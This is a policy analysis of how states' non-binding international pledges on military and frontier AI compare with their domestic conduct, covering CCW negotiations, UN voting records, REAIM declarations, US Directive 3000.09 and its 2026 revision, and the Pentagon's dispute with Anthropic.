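# States' International AI Pledges, Their Conduct at Home, and What the Difference Implies for Verification

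## What states have pledged and what counts as a gap

Governments have made public promises about artificial intelligence (AI) for about a decade, in United Nations meetings and at their own summits. Some concern weapons that can select and attack targets by themselves. Others concern the safety of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Nearly all are non-binding pledges, which create no legal duty, and no inspector checks whether governments keep them.

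The same governments buy drones, write military doctrine, fund research and pass or repeal laws. A gap is a mismatch between that conduct and what they pledged or declared. Gaps arise in different ways, and some involve no broken promise.

### Four families of promise

The oldest set of pledges comes from talks in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. They began expert meetings on autonomous weapons in 2014 and created a Group of Governmental Experts in 2016 (Blanchard and Goussac 2025, *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems*). In 2019 the group adopted 11 guiding principles. Under these, the laws of war apply to every weapon system, and humans remain responsible for decisions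 to use weapons because accountability cannot pass to a machine.

On 4 September 2026 the expert group agreed on a longer text that sets out elements for a possible future instrument. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, later told a preparatory meeting that the group had adopted its report by consensus, according to a United Nations transcript. The text leaves open whether it will become a treaty, a political declaration or nothing. In November the CCW's review conference ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty because of American and Russian opposition, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

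The UN General Assembly decides by majority vote, so no single state can block a resolution. Its disarmament resolutions are recommendations, but a state's vote puts its view on the public record. The Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023.

Declarations on responsible military AI cover software for intelligence, planning and logistics as well as weapons. In 2023, the Netherlands and South Korea launched a conference series on the subject in The Hague, called REAIM (Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain), and the United States launched its own Political Declaration. Each state chooses whether to endorse such declarations.

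At the AI summits at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023 and in Seoul in May 2024, governments pledged to cooperate on finding and testing for the risks of frontier AI. Several founded AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced models. Some of these institutes have since changed their names.

### What "non-binding" means in law

The International Law Commission, the UN body of jurists that works to codify international law, is drafting conclusions on non-binding agreements. The chair of its drafting committee presented the first five in June 2026 (Fife, *Non-legally binding international agreements*, 2026). They define a non-binding agreement as a written agreement between states or international organisations that "as such does not create any rights or obligations" and has no other binding effect under international law.

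Whether a text is legally binding depends on the participants' common intention. A statement in the text that it is not binding is "normally sufficient" to show that intention, though a contrary provision elsewhere, such as a clause on settling disputes, can cast doubt on it. Without such a statement, lawyers weigh the wording, the circumstances of adoption and the participants' later conduct together. The title is weak evidence of intention, since a document called a "memorandum of understanding" may be a treaty.

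American officials apply a similar test under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Coordination, Reporting and Publication of International Agreements* (2023). It separates international agreements from documents that carry only "political or moral weight", such as the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, the East-West accord on security and human rights in Europe. The rule also treats very general wording, with no objective criteria for judging performance, as a usual sign that the parties did not mean to bind themselves. A promise to ensure "appropriate" human judgement, for example, is easy to make but gives outsiders no standard by which to show a breach.

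Non-binding agreements can still have consequences. The United Nations special rapporteur on the topic, Mathias Forteau, warned in a first report against inferring that they have no legal effect. Fife writes that courts may use them as evidence of how states understand an existing treaty, and that a participant's domestic law may make them binding at home. According to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements (Part I)*, they also create moral and political incentives to comply and can lead to binding agreements.

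States negotiate as though these texts carry weight. At the expert group's closing session, Türkiye sought to limit what its consent would mean, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. Its delegate said that the elements create no new obligations, that the word "must" in them refers only to duties a state already has, and that references to human control do not require constant direct control over a weapon at every phase of its use. Türkiye probably would not have made these points if it thought the text had no weight.

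A public promise creates no duty, with one exception. Under the United Nations International Law Commission's 2006 guiding principles, a state's public declaration can bind it if the declaration shows "the will to be bound", and other states may then rely on it. The precedent is the 1974 Nuclear Tests judgment, in which the International Court of Justice held France to its statements that it would stop testing in the atmosphere. AI pledges rarely come near this threshold because governments mostly speak of intentions, ambitions and shared understandings.

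### Pledges and positions

A position is what a state wants from a negotiation. In September 2025 Brazil told the expert group, on behalf of 42 countries, that they were ready to negotiate an instrument based on the draft elements. A year later more than 70 states supported using the elements as the basis for negotiation, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

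If one of those states buys a weapon next year that attacks without an operator's approval, it does not break its pledge. It has offered to accept a rule together with others, and it may want the treaty precisely because it does not want to disarm alone. Critics may find the purchase embarrassing, but it is a gap only if the state has separately said something about its own conduct now, for example that it does not possess such weapons or will always keep a person in charge of them.

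Texts that states agree by consensus fall between the two. The Permanent Representation of Italy to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) announced in September that the 128 parties had agreed on the basic elements for defining lethal autonomous weapons and their use. Türkiye accepted the same text as a "technical reference". Türkiye's reading is the safer guide to what states have promised, because the elements describe what an instrument might contain and no state promised to act on them in the meantime. The 2019 principles are a firmer guide, because in them the parties affirmed what already applies to all weapons, including their own.

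### Weapons, software and verification

From here on, "autonomous weapon" means a weapon that, once someone has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human action. States dispute the exact definition. *A Compilation of Materials Apparently Reflective of States' Views* (Harvard Law School PILAC, 2020) noted that no international legal instrument on armed conflict defined the term. The expert group's text has not changed this, because it is not a treaty.

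The US Department of Defense counts a weapon as autonomous if it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", even if a human supervisor can override it. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call this broad definition the standard view and point out that it covers missile interceptors, missiles that home in on radar and even landmines, all of which armed forces have used for decades. They recommend using the broad definition as a base and adding detail for each purpose, because one label for so many systems makes the discussion less clear.

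The expert group's 2026 wording is close to the American one. It covers a combination of weapons and technology "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with loss of life as the result and without intervention by a human operator. The chair explained that "capable" applies to the whole phrase, so a drone that can attack by itself is an autonomous weapon even if its owner normally has a pilot approve each strike. The group considered defining these weapons by their design purpose or primary function but did not adopt either approach. The chair also distinguished a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation that soldiers have picked out themselves, from a class of targets, such as tanks. If soldiers set only the class and the machine decides which objects to attack, the weapon remains within the definition.

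Much military AI does not itself fire weapons. Targeting-support software, for example, proposes or ranks targets for a person to approve, so most definitions of an autonomous weapon exclude it. This boundary is not firm, however. Earlier drafts of the expert group's text required technological components to be "functionally integrated" with the weapon, whereas the final version requires only that they operate together. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the lawyer Aurel Sari argues that this could bring in parts of a wider network, such as a sensor or an analytical program, merely because they can supply an autonomous weapon with targets. Those parts might then also need a legal weapons review, in which a state checks that it can use a new weapon lawfully. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires the protocol's parties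 to carry out such reviews. The chair maintained that the new phrase means the same as the old one. Sari doubts this, with some reason, because in a modern network the sensor that finds a target and the launcher that strikes it may change from one attack to the next.

Verification means collecting and judging evidence on whether a party follows a rule, in a way that other parties can trust. Inspectors at a missile base do this. Confidence-building measures, such as exchanging military manuals or visiting each other's laboratories, may reduce mistrust between states, but they do not prove compliance.

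### Six kinds of gap

The table sorts gaps by how they arise. The examples for contradiction, formal compliance and lapse are invented, and the others are real.

| Kind of gap | How it arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | Practice violates the words | A state promises that a person will approve every strike, then fields a weapon that strikes without approval |
| Narrow definition | The words leave the state's own systems out | Britain in 2017 disclaimed autonomous weapons under a definition that no existing machine met |
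| Excluded field | The pledge omits military use | The General Assembly's March 2024 resolution on trustworthy AI concerns only non-military systems |
| Formal compliance | A person approves but scrutinises little | An officer clears a list of computer-generated targets at a few seconds each |
| Reversal | A new government drops the pledge | President Trump in January 2025 revoked the executive order behind much of the previous administration's AI safety policy |
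| Lapse | A state misses the date for a promised step | A government promises a testing body by the next summit and arrives without one |

Britain's position on autonomous weapons shows how a definition can narrow what a state disclaims. In 2017 the Ministry of Defence reserved the word "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". It added that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and "no intention of developing them". Nothing on the market had such understanding, so no purchase could have made the statement false. Lundgren and Wood conclude that the definition appears to have served a political aim. The ministry replaced it in 2022 with a less strict one. Still, Britain had published its definition, and a narrow definition need not involve bad faith. The gap is between what Britain disclaimed and what most listeners would have thought it disclaimed.

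When a pledge excludes a field, a government's conduct in that field also complies with the pledge as written. A mismatch appears only when someone presents a pledge about civilian AI as if it restrained the armed forces.

Formal compliance is harder to identify, because pledges of human control seldom specify how long a person must look at a target, what information they must see or how often they should say no. A few seconds' glance is formal compliance if a state has promised only that a human will approve each attack, but it begins to look like a contradiction if the state has promised careful human judgement. The same practice may therefore be classified differently in two countries because their pledges are worded differently.

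The UN secretary-general called for a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026, and the year is ending without one. This counts as a gap only for states that had promised to meet the deadline.

Some states openly refuse to make a commitment. At the September session, Türkiye repeated its view that the expert group's work should not be a step towards a legally binding instrument. A state that takes this position and then builds autonomous weapons may deserve criticism, but there is no gap between its words and its conduct. However, a refusal covers only what the state refused. The United States opposed a treaty mandate in November 2026, but it had launched its own declaration on military AI three years earlier, so its conduct can still be judged against that declaration.

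### How outsiders see what a state does

Armed forces do not disclose most of what they do with AI, so researchers piece it together from several sources. Procurement records show what a ministry bought and sometimes what it wanted the software to do. Doctrine and official statements set out how commanders are supposed to use a system, which may differ from how they use it in combat. Investigators can identify a drone's sensors and processors from its wreckage, but they can seldom tell whether it chose its target or followed a pilot's command, because that depends on its software and the mode selected before the attack. Information about decisions inside a headquarters usually comes from leaks and journalists' interviews. Litigation occasionally forces the release of documents years later.

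The evidence for a claim about a state's conduct can have one of three grades:

- Officially confirmed: the state acknowledges the conduct, or its own published contracts, budgets or court filings show it.
- Documented by several independent sources: separate lines of evidence, for instance recovered parts and interviews with the unit that used the weapon, point the same way.
- Alleged and disputed: the claim rests on a single source or on sources that depend on one another, or the evidence conflicts.

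If ten newspapers repeat a claim from the same anonymous official, they count as one source. A denial does not by itself lower a well-documented claim to the third grade, but readers should know about it. Grades apply to individual claims rather than whole stories, because a government may confirm that it uses a targeting program while the time its officers spend on each target remains in dispute. When a ministry states that a person approves every strike, it confirms its policy but not that its soldiers follow it.

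Secrecy biases this record towards open societies, because a country with published budgets, freedom-of-information laws, independent courts and a free press leaves far more evidence than one without them. Researchers' methods add to the bias. The Harvard compilation of states' legal views drew on searches of government websites in English and in other languages its team could read. Such searches find little from a ministry that publishes nothing online. War reduces the bias slightly, because an army cannot keep the internal components of its drones secret once it loses them on the battlefield.

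Open states also keep some information secret. US law requires agencies to report important non-binding instruments to Congress, but it exempts those concluded under the authorities of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies, so some military pledges may be as hard to see as the conduct they concern. Finding more gaps for the United States or Israel than for China is therefore poor evidence that China keeps its word better. It is safer to compare each state's pledges with its own conduct than to rank states against each other.

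## Recorded positions on autonomous weapons in Geneva and New York

Most states' pledges on military AI are in the records of two UN forums, the CCW in Geneva and the General Assembly in New York. The rest are in a few declarations that governments endorsed at conferences outside the UN.

### How the CCW decides

The CCW is a framework treaty, with general articles and five protocols that each deal with particular weapons or their remnants. States accept the protocols separately, so a sixth protocol on autonomous weapons would bind only those that chose to join it. But the parties must agree by consensus to negotiate a protocol, and again on its text. A government can therefore block a protocol that it would have been free not to join. It may want to because outsiders would probably judge every army by the new rule, including those of states that stayed out.

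Consensus also makes it easier to compare states' pledges with their conduct. Russia, the United States, China, India and Israel are all parties to the CCW, so any text the parties adopt has the assent of all five, whereas a state that votes against a General Assembly resolution makes no pledge by doing so.

In the guiding principles of 2019, the parties affirmed that the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons and that humans remain responsible for their use. They also agreed that a state developing or acquiring a new weapon must determine whether its use would be lawful, that it should consider safeguards against hacking and theft, and that risk assessment should be part of designing and testing weapons. They set no standard for how much human involvement is enough.

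According to Automated Decision Research, the parties instructed the expert group in 2023 to "further consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument". They left open what kind of instrument it would be. The group met for 30 days over three years and worked from a draft that its chair kept revising. The chair described the result to a preparatory meeting in September 2026, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The agreed elements characterise the weapons, affirm that the laws of war apply to them, and require human judgement and control. They also include measures on accountability and on reducing risk throughout a weapon's life. The risk measures are based on a requirement that people can understand how the weapon will be used and what effects to expect in different circumstances.

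The group asked the Review Conference in November to endorse these elements "without prejudice to the result of future discussions". Britain called the report a significant milestone, and China welcomed it. The Austrian delegate told the same meeting that the outcome fell well below Austria's expectations, because a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and important paragraphs had been dropped. The delegate still wanted the elements to serve as the basis for negotiations, and warned that "another deliberative mandate will not solve any outstanding issues".

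### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

Seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) brought the Review Conference a proposal to open negotiations, as reported in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Halfway through the week, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, according to Jurist.

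*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what happened to the proposal. It appeared in a newsletter of Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty. The drafting took place behind closed doors, so parts of the account depend on what delegates said in the corridors.

The proposal was to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. A clear majority backed it early in the week, and a dozen states wanted to finish within a year. Russia had held up the conference on Monday by blocking its agenda. By Thursday evening, all the operative parts of the proposal were in square brackets, which diplomats put around words that not everyone accepts. The alternatives included replacing "negotiate" with "consider and formulate", the verbs of the 2023 mandate, and "protocol" with "instrument or instruments". Another sentence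 suggested that the new text would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law and add rules only "where necessary". Løvold blames both the United States and Russia for weakening the proposal but does not say which of them asked for which phrase.

On Friday afternoon a new draft proposed negotiations on a "framework protocol". Hardly anyone seemed to know what that meant, since the CCW is itself a framework with protocols. Over the following hours the treaty's supporters repeatedly conceded wording to win over Moscow and Washington. They changed "framework protocol" to "protocol", then to an instrument that would mix binding and non-binding provisions, with "the presumption of a protocol", and then removed the presumption.

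At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the screen showed a proposal to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", which no longer committed states to a treaty. Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and its head of delegation reportedly said that the delegation had no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations. By 3:30 a.m., "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

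The evidence against Russia is more specific than the evidence against the United States. The American delegation favoured voluntary norms over treaty prohibitions, according to Jurist, and the outcome suits that preference. But in Løvold's account, Russia refused the last compromise.

Under the final wording, the parties are to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The expert group will do this in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend either a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, defended the result as a "significant step forward", while the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted the lack of a clear negotiating mandate. Thöni's view has some merit, because the group had previously been drafting only elements of an instrument and must now draft the instrument itself. However, any one party can still block its content,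 legal form or adoption. Supporters of a treaty could also negotiate one outside the CCW, as other coalitions did to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, though the United States, Russia and China joined neither ban.

### General Assembly votes on autonomous weapons

Member states vote twice on each General Assembly resolution on disarmament. The First Committee, which includes all 193 member states, votes in the autumn, and the plenary usually votes a few weeks later. Attendance varies, so the two totals can differ even if no government changed its mind. In 2023, 26 states did not take part in the plenary vote. The figures below give votes in favour, votes against and abstentions, in that order.

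| Resolution | First Committee | Plenary |
|---|---|---|
| 78/241 (2023) | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 |
| 79/62 (2024) | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 |
| 80/57 (2025) | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 |
| Draft of October 2026 | 163 in favour | – |

The committee figure for 2023 comes from Human Rights Watch (2024). The figures for the following years come from three Stop Killer Robots reports: *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024), *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) and *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The 163 committee votes in 2026 were seven more than in 2025 and one fewer than in 2023, so support in the committee has hardly changed.

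The next table shows how eight states voted in the plenary. The first two columns are based on the official roll-calls in the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023) and *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024). The third is based on a United Nations press release, *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025), which lists only the states that voted against or abstained, so a state it does not list either voted yes or did not vote.

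| State | 78/241 (2023) | 79/62 (2024) | 80/57 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | Yes | No |
| Russia | No | No | No |
| China | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained |
| India | No | Abstained | Yes or did not vote |
| Israel | Abstained | Abstained | No |
| Britain | Yes | Yes | Yes or did not vote |
| South Korea | Yes | Yes | Yes or did not vote |
| Ukraine | Yes | Abstained | Yes or did not vote |

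Russia opposed the resolution in all three votes, and China abstained each time. Britain and South Korea voted for it twice and in 2025 neither opposed it nor abstained. The United States supported it twice under President Biden and opposed it in the first year of President Trump's second term. Israel moved from abstention to opposition that same year. India moved from opposition to abstention. In *India's Explanation of Vote* (2024), the Permanent Mission of India to the UN said the country had abstained that year because the CCW's expert group was already dealing with the whole subject "in a comprehensive and inclusive" manner. Ukraine also abstained in 2024, as did Poland, Romania and the three Baltic states, which are all close to Russia's war. Of these six, only Poland abstained again in 2025.

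A vote for the three General Assembly resolutions commits a state to very little, because none of them requires it to stop developing, buying or using an autonomous weapon that it considers lawful. In the 2023 resolution, the Assembly asked the Secretary-General for a report, with the views of organisations, scientists and industry in an annex, according to CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons*. The 2024 resolution led to consultations in New York that were open to all states, including those outside the CCW. The third, the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), calls on the CCW's parties to work towards completing the elements "with a view to future negotiations". Its preamble stresses the importance of the human role in the use of force and reaffirms that no one may use a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war.

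States also voted on separate paragraphs in 2025, and these votes show more precisely where they disagree. Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) lists the plenary results. The paragraph affirming that international law applies to autonomous weapons passed by 147 votes to none, with 9 abstentions. The call to complete the elements with a view to negotiations passed by 138 to 5, with 14 abstentions. The states in the minority object to new rules and to the process that might produce them, but not to the principle that existing rules apply.

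Austria introduced the resolution in 2023 with 42 co-sponsors and in 2024 with 27, according to Human Rights Watch. The text of resolution 80/57 names no sponsors. The UN library's entry for resolution 80/57 lists additional sponsors, including China and Russia, almost certainly because of a cataloguing error. China abstained on the resolution and Russia voted against it, and the entry takes its list from the record of a meeting other than the one at which the General Assembly adopted the resolution.

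### Votes on military AI and nuclear command

On the same day in December 2025, the Assembly adopted two resolutions on wider military uses of AI. One, on AI in the military domain generally, passed by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against it. China and India neither opposed it nor abstained. Reaching Critical Will records the earlier committee vote on the draft as 163 to 5, with 5 abstentions, while *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) gives 166 in favour.

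This resolution is also mild. It urges states to address the opportunities and challenges of military AI and arranges a three-day exchange of views. The United States had supported a similar text in 2024. Klare quotes the American delegation's explanation of why it changed its vote, which objected to "creating a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". Nothing in the resolution creates such a regime, so the objection was to where the process might lead.

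The other resolution was the Assembly's first on AI in the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons. The Assembly demanded that states maintain human control and oversight of these systems until they have eliminated nuclear weapons. The committee approved the resolution by 115 to 8 with 44 abstentions, and the plenary adopted it by 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions. Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States were among the nine states that voted against it in the plenary.

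This vote does not show that those governments want machines to launch nuclear weapons. In 2022 Britain, France and the United States jointly told the other parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty that they would keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. A state may share a resolution's aim and still reject its wording, its link to disarmament or the Assembly's right to make the demand. A "no" vote is therefore weaker evidence of what a state refuses to do than an explicit statement would be.

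### Declarations outside the UN

The first REAIM summit, in The Hague in February 2023, ended with a call to action that about 60 states endorsed, including the United States and China. Israel attended but did not endorse it. The text called for the responsible use of military AI and invited states to draw up national frameworks and strategies, but it did not require them to give up any weapon.

At the same summit the United States presented its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which it revised in November 2023. This is the more useful yardstick, because it lists measures that armed forces should take. Endorsing states should:

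- conduct legal reviews, and have senior officials oversee AI applications with serious consequences, such as weapons
- train personnel to understand a system's limits, so that they do not trust its output too readily
- give each system an explicit, well-defined use, and test it for that use throughout its life
- build in safeguards, including the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways

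The declaration also calls for military AI to be used within a responsible human chain of command. It does not require a person to approve each attack, and it does not ban any kind of weapon. The February version included a clause on human control over nuclear decisions, but the November version left it out. More than 50 states have endorsed the declaration, including Britain and South Korea but not China, Russia or India.

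The second REAIM summit, in Seoul in September 2024, produced a "Blueprint for Action", which again drew about 60 endorsements. The United States endorsed it, but China declined. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 participating countries signed a set of 20 principles, according to Reuters. Britain, South Korea and Ukraine signed, but the United States and China did not. The principles include human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessment and testing.

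The United States' refusal in Spain fits the change in its General Assembly votes a few months earlier. China endorsed less in this series than the United States did, supporting only the general call made in The Hague.

### The case for existing law

Several governments argue that new international rules are unnecessary. The Russian delegate put this most plainly at the preparatory meeting in September 2026. The delegate said that international law is "fully applicable" to weapons that use AI and that Russia sees no "convincing arguments" for additional restrictions or prohibitions. In Russia's view, human control is an important means of ensuring that such weapons comply with the law, but each state should decide what form it takes. Russia also sees large advantages in these weapons and says they can reduce the harmful effects of their use. It wants the expert group to remain a forum for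 discussion.

The American position in 2025 and 2026 overlapped with the Russian one, but the United States favoured voluntary norms among states, while Russia relied on existing law.

The legal core of the argument is sound. The laws of war require an attacker using any weapon to distinguish soldiers from civilians, to avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain, and to take precautions. A commander who sends an autonomous weapon that cannot tell soldiers from civilians into a crowded town therefore breaks the law even without a new treaty. Even the supporters of resolution 80/57 accepted in its preamble that new technologies could help protect civilians in certain circumstances, and a broad ban might exclude weapons that do so. Defenders of existing law can add that states which ignore the present rules would probably ignore new ones too.

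National measures, above all legal weapons reviews, testing and training, are supposed to cover the rest. But Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires only the protocol's parties to review new weapons, and the United States, India and Israel are not parties. The United States reviews its weapons under its own policy, which it can change. Even where a review is compulsory, the state that wants the weapon conducts the review itself and need not publish the result.

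Most governments at the Review Conference held that the laws of war were written without automated targeting decisions in mind. Austria had warned in September that without common rules there would be "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations", which could weaken the law. This objection is strongest on human control, because existing treaties contain no express rule on how closely a person must supervise a weapon that chooses its own targets. Two armies can both say they obey the law even if one has an officer check every target and the other has an officer switch on the weapon and leave.

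If each state decides for itself what human control means, its claim to exercise control is almost impossible to refute. Russia's statement rules out little except weapons that nobody controls at all. China supports rules in principle but defines the weapons narrowly, which creates a similar difficulty.

### Reporting and verification

None of these texts provides for verification, and their provisions on reporting are limited. The report that the Assembly requested in 2023 collected opinions about autonomous weapons and did not examine what states possess or use. Resolution 80/57 requests no report and only puts the subject on the next session's agenda. The UN's disarmament office was to prepare a summary of the exchange of views on military AI, which would also record what governments say.

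The declarations outside the UN go slightly further. States that endorse the Political Declaration undertake to publicize their commitment and to release appropriate information about how they carry it out. The A Coruña principles encourage governments to share information on their national oversight arrangements where consistent with national security. In both cases the state chooses what to disclose, and no outside body is responsible for checking the disclosures against other evidence.

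In Geneva, the chair's account of the September elements mentions accountability but not exchanges of reports or inspections. It is still unclear whether the instrument due by 2028 will contain either. Parties to the CCW's amended protocol on landmines and booby-traps must already report annually on how they apply it, so a reporting duty would have a precedent. But governments write these reports themselves, and the protocol gives no inspector the right to check them.

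## The United States: military pledges and military use

When the United States launched its Political Declaration on military AI in 2023, it pledged to follow the same measures it asked other governments to adopt. Most of them were already Pentagon policy. The Department of Defense's rulebook for autonomous weapons, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), repeats ethical principles that the secretary of defense adopted in 2020. The principles require that AI systems have "explicit, well-defined uses" and that people be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The declaration contains nearly the same requirements. It therefore added little new for the American armed forces, but it gave other governments some reason to expect that these policies would continue.

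A pledge that a state carries out through internal policy lasts only as long as that policy. In the United States, even legal reviews of weapons rest on department rules that the Pentagon can rewrite without consulting Congress or the other governments that endorsed the declaration.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, took effect on 25 January 2023 and replaced a 2012 version. It bans no type of weapon. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, which predates the 2023 version, pointed out that the phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in Pentagon policy. The 2023 text does not contain it either.

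The procedure starts with the type of weapon. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets, or a specific group of targets, that an operator has selected. A homing missile that a pilot fires at a particular ship is an example. An autonomous weapon selects targets itself, and it needs approval from senior officials unless an exemption applies. The directive exempts:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode
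- weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people on board, against sudden or massed attacks, provided that an operator supervises them and they target only equipment
- weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, on the same two conditions
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment

All other autonomous weapons need approval twice.

| Stage | Who must approve | Main points they must verify |
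|---|---|---|
| Before formal development | The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | The design allows appropriate human judgment and accounts for risks to non-targets; test plans exist; lawyers have completed a preliminary review |
| Before fielding | The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman | Tests cover realistic conditions, including enemy countermeasures; training is adequate; monitoring is in place; lawyers have completed their review |

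An approved weapon must go through both stages again if its algorithms, missions, targets or surroundings change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it.

In cases of "urgent military need", any of these four officials may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review. The directive sets no time limit on waivers and does not require the Pentagon to announce them. A waiver does not remove the separate duties to test the weapon and have lawyers review it, but the senior officials would no longer have to confirm that anyone had done so.

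The central requirement is that a weapon's design must leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate", but it sets some conditions that engineers can test. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls, see the system's status and switch its functions on and off. The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area the commander intended, or else break off or ask the operator for further input. But no rule requires a person to approve each target or spend a minimum time on the decision. An officer who sends drones to look for tanks in a defined area for an hour could meet the standard if the reviewers accepted the design.

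The wording is flexible for good reason. A ship's crew under missile attack has no time to approve each interception, while an operator whose drone is searching a town may have several minutes. A single fixed rule would be too strict for the ship or too lax for the drone. Human Rights Watch (2023) nevertheless criticised the revised directive for its ambiguous key terms and for keeping the waiver.

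The Pentagon has also disclosed so little about how the review works in practice that outsiders cannot tell whether it has ever stopped a weapon. In 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense (2023) that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. The outlet inferred that either no programme had met the criteria or any that did had received a waiver. After the 2023 update, officials repeatedly declined to discuss individual weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

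### The revision ordered in 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, on AI in the military and the intelligence agencies. It gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a review every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline was 3 September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version since then, though it may have finished one without announcing it. The 2023 text is therefore still the best public guide to its rules.

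DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the memorandum also directs the armed forces to adopt AI faster and reverses several of the Biden administration's oversight requirements. That month Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risks of a hurried update to the directive. Gallego (2026) asked what the department would do to limit the danger to American and allied troops if the new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or left commanders less able to exercise judgment.

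Outside analysts disagree about how much the directive needs to change. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* favours a limited update. The CSIS analysis goes further, proposing to treat the whole "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. That could bring targeting-support software under the directive for the first time.

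The Pentagon has also revised its targeting doctrine. According to Sputnik's *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026), people initiate actions under current rules, but the new text describes a possible move to systems in which AI initiates them under human control. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet relaying Western press reports of an internal document, so this is weak evidence for the wording. It also quoted a spokesman for the Joint Chiefs, who acknowledged the revision and attributed it to several years of study.

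Revising the directive does not by itself create a gap between pledge and conduct, because the declaration does not bar states from changing national policy. But if the new version dropped senior oversight or testing of weapons, the United States would be reversing its position by abandoning measures it asked others to adopt. It has already reversed course in its diplomacy, changing its vote on military AI at the General Assembly and not joining the REAIM principles of 2026. Neither step formally withdrew the 2023 declaration.

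Congress could make the policy more durable by putting parts of it into law, since a statute, unlike a directive, would bind the department until Congress changed it. A Senate panel has approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

### "Any lawful use" and the dispute with Anthropic

In January 2026 Secretary Hegseth promised an "AI-first" strategy that would secure American military dominance. On 9 January he also ordered the Pentagon to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. The Arms Control Association took this to imply that the Pentagon would reconsider its earlier restraints.

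The phrase "any lawful use" is hard to reconcile with the promise to give each AI system an explicit, well-defined use. It sets a legal limit but describes no particular task, and a department cannot test a general-purpose model for every lawful purpose. However, the Pentagon could buy unrestricted access to a model and then define and test each use separately. The order would conflict with the promise only if units deployed the model without taking those steps, and no public evidence settles whether they have.

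The order soon led to a conflict with Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models. Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and in mass surveillance at home. The Pentagon responded in February and March with what the Arms Control Association calls "unprecedented coercive actions". *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that the government barred the company from providing services to the armed forces and recruited other suppliers, including OpenAI.

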